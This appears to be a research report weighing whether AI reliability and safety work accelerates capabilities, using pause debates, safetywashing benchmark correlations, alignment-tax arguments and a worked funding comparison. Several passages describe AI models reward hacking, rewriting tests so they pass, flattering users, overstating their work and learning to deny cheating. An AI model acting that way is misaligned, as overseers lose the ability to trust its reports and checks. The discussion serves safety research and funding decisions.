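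Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is larger in practice, partly because he doubts that China would go on to push the frontier very far. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

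One reader of StanislavKrym's post used an invented example to defend Amodei's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and only 60% when a rival does, Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by leaving the race. The same example would support slowing down if every company did it together, but governments showed little interest at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader called the proposal a Cold War playbook. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

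### How many days a slowdown buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long some of these measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full research automation by about 2 months and white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months. These are all middle values from very wide ranges.

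The estimates give a rough idea of r for a slowdown. If a 42-day delay adds only 2.5 days in the end, faster progress later makes up the other 39.5, so r is about 0.94. In the worst case, the frontier stands still for all 42 days, and the delay alone would do harm if later days were worth over about 6% more than today's. In practice, researchers can keep improving existing models during the delay, so the actual trade is smaller. But most of the benefit has to come from what Anthropic does with the delay, such as improving its security.

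Waiting periods gain more time because they slow the feedback loop directly. The 14-day version, kept up for years, would gain about as much time as a lasting 10% increase in research effort would take away, so a single large improvement in agents' reliability could cancel the gain.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that the delays are real, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company's documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it kept shipping products. According to the post, Anthropic probably did move the date, because its prospectus also mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz writes that the labs haven't given them full employee-level access, partly to protect trade secrets.

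The waiting period also exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Reliability work is hard to classify because training an agent to admit unfinished work could count as alignment, but it would also make the agent more useful for building the next model. If Anthropic treats such work as safety research, it can use its newest model on it from the first day, and part of the feedback loop that the rule is meant to slow will continue.

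## How researchers and funders decide whether to do the work

Nobody can measure how many days sooner a reliability project brings powerful AI, so researchers and funders use rougher tests to decide whether to do the work. Most of these tests go back to a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom thought people had little power to stop technology altogether but some power over the order in which inventions arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that could wipe out humanity, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The world is safer if the ability to make a new vaccine in weeks arrives before the ability to engineer a virus, even if both arrive in the same decade.

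The principle is harder to apply when developing one technology leads to another, which Bostrom later called a technology coupling. His example was brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. He thought emulation might be a safer route to powerful AI than others, but that the research could teach engineers enough about brains to build a less safe, brain-inspired AI first. Someone deciding whether to fund emulation therefore has to consider both possibilities.

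More reliable agents help both safety and capabilities research, since an agent that can finish a week-long safety experiment can usually finish a week-long experiment on a better training method. Steven Byrnes in effect objected to Abram Demski that the two benefits are too closely linked for such work to favor safety. A project can weaken the link by choosing which tasks to make agents reliable at. Training an agent to find gaps in the evidence that a model is safe would help capabilities researchers less than training it to fix its own code.

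### Judging a method net of general capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika turned Bostrom's principle into a rule for individual projects. They point out that a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so nobody can tell whether extra intelligence makes the world safer. The effect of a method that raises a safety score only by making the model smarter is therefore unclear. They ask researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes the model's results on tests of general ability. The method counts as safety progress if it improves the balance between the two, and the most cautious choice is a method that leaves general ability almost unchanged.

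The comparison needs a baseline because safety scores often rise with ability. Suppose that among existing agents, each extra point on a test of general ability goes with 0.8 extra points on a test of truthful reporting. A method that adds 5 points of ability and 4 points of truthful reporting only follows this trend, while one that adds 1 point of ability and 6 points of truthful reporting puts the agent 5.2 points above it. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot image classifiers in this way. The more accurate classifiers are generally better at noticing unfamiliar images, but some training methods improve this skill without improving accuracy.

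Their advice on truthfulness also applies to agents. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two because accuracy is a general capability. For an agent, finishing long tasks and recovering from errors correspond to accuracy, while reporting truthfully what it did corresponds to honesty. Under this rule, a safety researcher would leave most work on long tasks to the companies.

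Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study the dangers of such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many neglected problems didn't require them, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field build better models and then study those. This has largely happened. By 2026 researchers had models that cheated and deceived in ways worth studying, though safety researchers' own work on RLHF had helped the field build them.

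### Whether a safety score merely tracks capability

A company can also present ordinary progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also worked on, tested how easily this can happen. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. The tests were weighted so that this score captured as much of the difference between models as possible, about 71%.

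Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The group treats correlations under 40% as low.

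| Measure | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Confidence and accuracy together | 96% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical choices in text games | −50% |
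| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

For the two calibration measures, the comparison is with accuracy on a single knowledge test.

The choice between the Brier score and RMS calibration error matters because the Brier score also rewards ability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from ability. A company could therefore report a better Brier score for every new model without making any of them better at judging their own work. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and would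 be zero for both agents.

The results suggest which reliability problems general progress was unlikely to solve by itself in 2024. More capable models flattered users more and were hardly better calibrated. Two years later, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency still lagged well behind accuracy but calibration had improved markedly. A low correlation with general capability can therefore go out of date within two years, perhaps because companies start working on the problem.

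A low correlation, though, shows only that ordinary AI progress hasn't improved a given aspect of reliability, not how improving it would affect AI progress. Greater consistency could speed up progress, for example, because a more consistent agent can work alone for longer. The twelve capability tests also include no long tasks done with tools, so a method that doubled the amount of work an agent could do unattended might not change its capability score.

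A fairer test would measure how much supervision a method saves. A laboratory could train two copies of an agent, only one of them with the new method, and give both to researchers without telling them which is which. The researchers would use them for engineering work that a program can score and for analysis that only an expert can judge. If the method saves as many hours of supervision on engineering as on analysis, capabilities research gains at least as much as safety research, regardless of the method's benchmark results. If nearly all the savings are on analysis, the method favours safety.

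### Methods that companies want to use

Others see commercial value as an advantage. An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an AI system that behaves as intended rather than one that doesn't. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the best outcome would be a safety method that also makes the system more capable, because companies would have to adopt it to stay competitive. On this view, methods that carry an alignment tax will lose out as long as the incentives to build more capable AI are so strong.

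The main example is RLHF, which made models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous output. Every leading company adopted it, probably because it made the models more useful. For example, Anthropic reported in 2022 that alignment training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) lost some ability.

Many people in the field seem open to this view. The same post describes a poll of more than 100 alignment researchers who had received grants, in which about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more opposed to such research than they were. Researchers who already do this work have a reason to defend it, but the gap between expected and actual opposition suggests that some had kept their views to themselves.

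One reader of the post objected that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training against harm. If a company asked its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harm, the model would probably become more useful, which means that the training against harm makes it less useful. Reliability training can have the same problem. An agent that admits it failed on a third of its tasks may look worse to a buyer than one that claims to have finished them all, even if their work is equally good. Companies would then have a reason to train agents to succeed at tasks and put less effort into making them honest.

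Another reader noted that safety work could make AI more useful on average while some dangerous system remained easier to build than any safe one. RLHF is consistent with this, because it made chatbots more useful but doesn't show that anyone can make a far more capable system safe without extra effort or expense.

If every company wants to use a method, companies also have a reason to develop it themselves, which weakens the argument about adoption. For example, a safeguard that slows agents down might add 10 days' worth of safety if every company used it, but only 2 if 20% did. A fix that customers will pay for might add 6 days' worth if every company used it, and 5.4 if 90% did. But if companies would have developed 70% of the fix without help, the researchers' contribution is only 1.6 days' worth, which is less than the safeguard adds even before counting the fix's effect on the pace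 of AI.

### Work that would happen anyway

The counterfactual question changes the inequality from the beginning of the report, which compared the preparation a project adds (S) with the cost of the time it takes away (v × A). If companies would have done a share d of the work anyway, the researchers are responsible for only the rest, and the project's net value is:

(1 − d) × (S − v × A)

If companies would have done part of a project anyway, its benefit and harm shrink by the same proportion, so a project that does net harm still does some. For example, a project with an S of 4, an A of 3 and a v of 2 does 2 days' worth of net harm. If companies would have done 80% of it anyway, the net harm falls to 0.4 days' worth. Habryka noticed this problem when people defended RLHF by saying that others would have developed it.

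The sign can change only if the researchers do the work differently from the companies. Let dₛ be the share of the preparation that companies would have supplied anyway, and dₐ the share of the speed-up. The net value is then:

(1 − dₛ) × S − v × (1 − dₐ) × A

If companies would have produced 80% of the speed-up but only half of the preparation, the same project adds 2 days' worth of preparation and does 1.2 days' worth of harm through the speed-up, for a net benefit of 0.8 days' worth. Researchers can aim for this by working on the parts of a problem that customers won't pay to have fixed.

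Reward hacking is a good test of the idea, because AI companies have started to care about it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* urges more safety researchers to work on it, partly because companies might settle for quick fixes that stop only the cheating they can see. But the post also says that companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem themselves, since cheating makes their models less useful and holds back further reinforcement learning. It adds that if they can't solve it alone, a safety researcher who helps them could speed up AI progress.

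Those two reasons can't both apply in full. The researcher's work does little harm or good if the companies would soon succeed by themselves, and a lot of both if they would fail. Either way, someone would still need to know whether the particular fix helps safety more than it helps the next training run.

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Bronson Schoen advised safety-minded staff inside AI companies, and people thinking of joining them, to first make sure they would be able to do work that the company wouldn't already do to improve capabilities. He worried most about reward hacking, because it is increasingly a capabilities problem. He warned against repeatedly adjusting training tasks and visible behaviour until the model looks better, since he expects companies to do that by default. This includes patching a training task after a model has exploited it, training against a particular kind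 of misconduct, and rerunning the same automated tests and retraining until the model passes.

His example of work that companies might not have done by default is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable. The model may still exploit the flaws, but it is no longer disobeying anyone when it does. Developers hope it therefore won't learn more broadly that it should deceive or disobey people, and will behave better once the instruction is gone. A company that only wants working code would concentrate on removing the flaws, whereas inoculation prompting deals with what the model learns from the flaws that developers miss.

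A reader of the post on reward hacking gave similar advice to researchers outside the companies. Companies will tend to buy better data and scoring, so outsiders should look for methods that work when nobody can tell whether the model cheated. The simplest would be to ask the model whether it cheated and lower its reward if it says yes. This relies on the model knowing what it did, which the reader thought likely. The method would matter more as models become too skilled for people to catch them cheating.

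The obvious risk is that the model learns to deny exploiting flaws even when it has. Researchers could check for this by planting flaws in some of the tasks, monitoring whether the model exploits them, and comparing its answers with the record. If it keeps exploiting the planted flaws but stops admitting it, the method has taught it to lie.

Even before agents, people advised safety researchers to leave commercial problems such as RLHF to the companies. One reply was that safety researchers sometimes work on a commercial problem in an uncommercial way. Redwood Research, for example, had tried to push a model's error rate far below what a chatbot company needed at the time. Building an agent that almost never fails on a narrow safety task might be a similar project. But as companies give agents more valuable work, they need lower error rates too, so less and less of the problem is uncommercial.

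### How funders have chosen

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to build better tests of what AI agents can do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it worthwhile because it could convince people that such systems were coming and let companies and governments tie precautions to measured abilities. She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each launch a risky project, the person who most overestimates its value will launch it, so a project can go ahead even if most informed people think it is harmful.

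Cotra therefore asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were less settled, and 11 of the 30 felt torn.

In his published answer, Oliver Habryka leaned positive but would have objected to a $5 million project that trained leading models on a wide variety of games. He thought training runs costing under $1 million were probably fine. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was one of the four who had no view. He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous abilities.

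One critic said that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had chosen the recipients herself, and her request opened by saying that she wanted to launch the project. Her employer was an influential funder in their field and the replies weren't anonymous, so recipients who hoped for a grant had a reason to reply favorably.

Missing replies are a smaller problem than those pressures, because 25 of the 47 people would still have supported the project even if all 17 who didn't answer had opposed it. But neither the vote count nor the criticism shows whether the people Cotra chose were right about the effects. The survey was also about measuring agents, not improving them.

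Open Philanthropy excluded projects to build more capable agents or tools from two requests for proposals offering grants of $300,000 to $3 million, according to *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a presentation about them. The presenter thought the benefits of most benchmarks outweighed the acceleration they might cause, and noted that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing them. Withholding a benchmark keeps competitors from using it to guide training, but also makes it less useful for convincing the public.

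The rule is easy to apply to a finished product but harder to apply to a benchmark, because developers can train against a good benchmark of long tasks. The presentation included a request for benchmarks whose hardest tasks take experts at least several hours, and companies most want agents to improve on those tasks.

Two years later Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. In its guide to those areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) made a second distinction, between competent and incompetent failures. For research on unintended misbehaviour, it wanted cases in which a model pursues an undesirable goal effectively. It applied the counterfactual test by excluding cases in which the model merely hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expected these to become rarer as developers make models more capable in general.

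Applied to agents, the rule would exclude work on an agent that forgets to run a test and allow work on one that rewrites the test to pass. Misleading reports are harder to classify, and according to the guide there is no bright line. The evidence to look for is actions that serve the same goal at several points in time or when the situation changes.

Researchers could apply that standard by checking which way an agent's errors go. An agent that makes honest mistakes should sometimes understate its work as well as overstate it. If nearly all its errors make the work look better, and if stricter review shifts them to whatever the reviewer doesn't check, the agent is behaving as if looking successful were its goal, which Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking. Work on this behaviour would then qualify for funding, although in a less capable agent it might have been mistaken for carelessness.

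The expectation behind the rule has only partly held up, because agents' results are still inconsistent. A funder who excludes all mistakes would also exclude the poor work that Greenblatt expects to persist longest, which is on tasks that experts can't easily check.

### What experts rank highly

Funders can also ask specialists which problems matter most. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Each person rated only the areas they knew, from 1 to 5, for importance (whether solving the problem would greatly reduce severe harm) and for tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress). Each area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

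Oversight and monitoring of agents came fourth, with an average of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Uncertainty quantification, which includes getting models to state how confident they should be, came 35th, with an average of 3.75 for both. Taken at face value, the ranking puts monitoring agents above making them better at judging their own work. The respondents also preferred practical evaluation to theory.

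The samples are too small to support fine distinctions. Nine people rated agent oversight and four rated uncertainty quantification. Only three people rated the top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, and all three gave it a perfect score for importance. If a fourth person had given it a 2, it would have dropped to a tie for eighth place.

The survey also didn't ask how much a solution would speed up AI, or how much of it companies would produce anyway, which is where critics and defenders of reliability work disagree. The importance and tractability ratings are both about S. One respondent did worry in a comment that advances in AI with both safe and dangerous uses could offset the safety benefits of forecasting new abilities. A later survey could add both questions to see whether the ranking changed.

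*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a more recent list of priorities, treats faster adoption as a benefit. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who took part as individuals. It describes concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of agents, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Its priorities for agents include benchmarks that predict reliability in real use, isolated environments that limit the effects of mistakes, and ways to intervene while an agent is running.

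They limit their list to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" allows research that does both, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept only if it improved safety more than capability. The standards differ because the documents have different purposes. Governments and companies that want to use agents have little reason to count adoption as a harm, but someone who thinks adoption funds more dangerous systems has to subtract that harm from the safety benefit.

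Laboratories check whether their own safety research makes models less capable. In work at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce alignment failures, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. This rule screens out methods with a high alignment tax, which the company would be unlikely to use, but it doesn't flag methods that make the model much more capable. A safety team worried about accelerating AI progress would also need a limit on capability gains.

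### A choice between two projects

Suppose a team of safety researchers has a year of funding and two proposals. In the first, they would train agents to recover from errors during long programming tasks. In the second, they would train agents to admit unfinished or unsupported results in research that no program can score, using a method that doesn't require anyone to know when the agent cheated. The numbers below are invented, except for the estimates of time lost to acceleration, which come from the earlier discussion.

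If nobody else did it, the recovery project would add 5 days' worth of preparation and bring powerful AI 4 days closer. But companies already train agents on long tasks, and most models handle broken tools well, so the team guesses that 90% of both effects would happen without the project. On that guess, the project itself would add 0.5 days' worth of preparation and bring powerful AI 0.4 days closer.

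The honesty project would add 4 days' worth of preparation and bring powerful AI 2 days closer. The team expects that companies would make reports honest even without the project where customers can check them, which would produce half of the speed-up. It expects companies to supply only 20% of the preparation, because the preparation depends on research where buyers rarely notice a misleading report. That leaves the project responsible for 3.2 days' worth of preparation and one day of speed-up.

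| Cost of each day of acceleration, in today's days | Net value of the recovery project | Net value of the honesty project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no time lost or regained later) | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| 1.8 (weak feedback loop) | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| 3.6 (stronger feedback loop) | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The honesty project is better in every row, so the team can prefer it without settling how much a lost day matters. Deciding whether to do either project is harder. If better agents strongly speed up the research that produces their successors, both projects do harm, and the team should look for work that adds almost no acceleration, such as monitoring agents for misconduct. Wei Dai's argument might also count against the honesty project if misleading reports are among the visible problems delaying a release.

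The guess about what companies would do matters as much as the guess about lost time. At a cost of 1.8, the honesty project stops being worthwhile if companies would do more than 55% of the preparation themselves, or if the full speed-up is more than about 3.6 days instead of 2.

The team can test some of this before committing the whole year. It can ask staff at two or three companies whether and when they plan to train for honest reporting on research that nobody can score. It can also spend the first two months on a small version of the method and measure how much supervision it saves on scored engineering and on expert analysis. If the savings are mostly on engineering, or if a company is already far along with the same method, the team should drop the method and spend the remaining ten months on monitoring.
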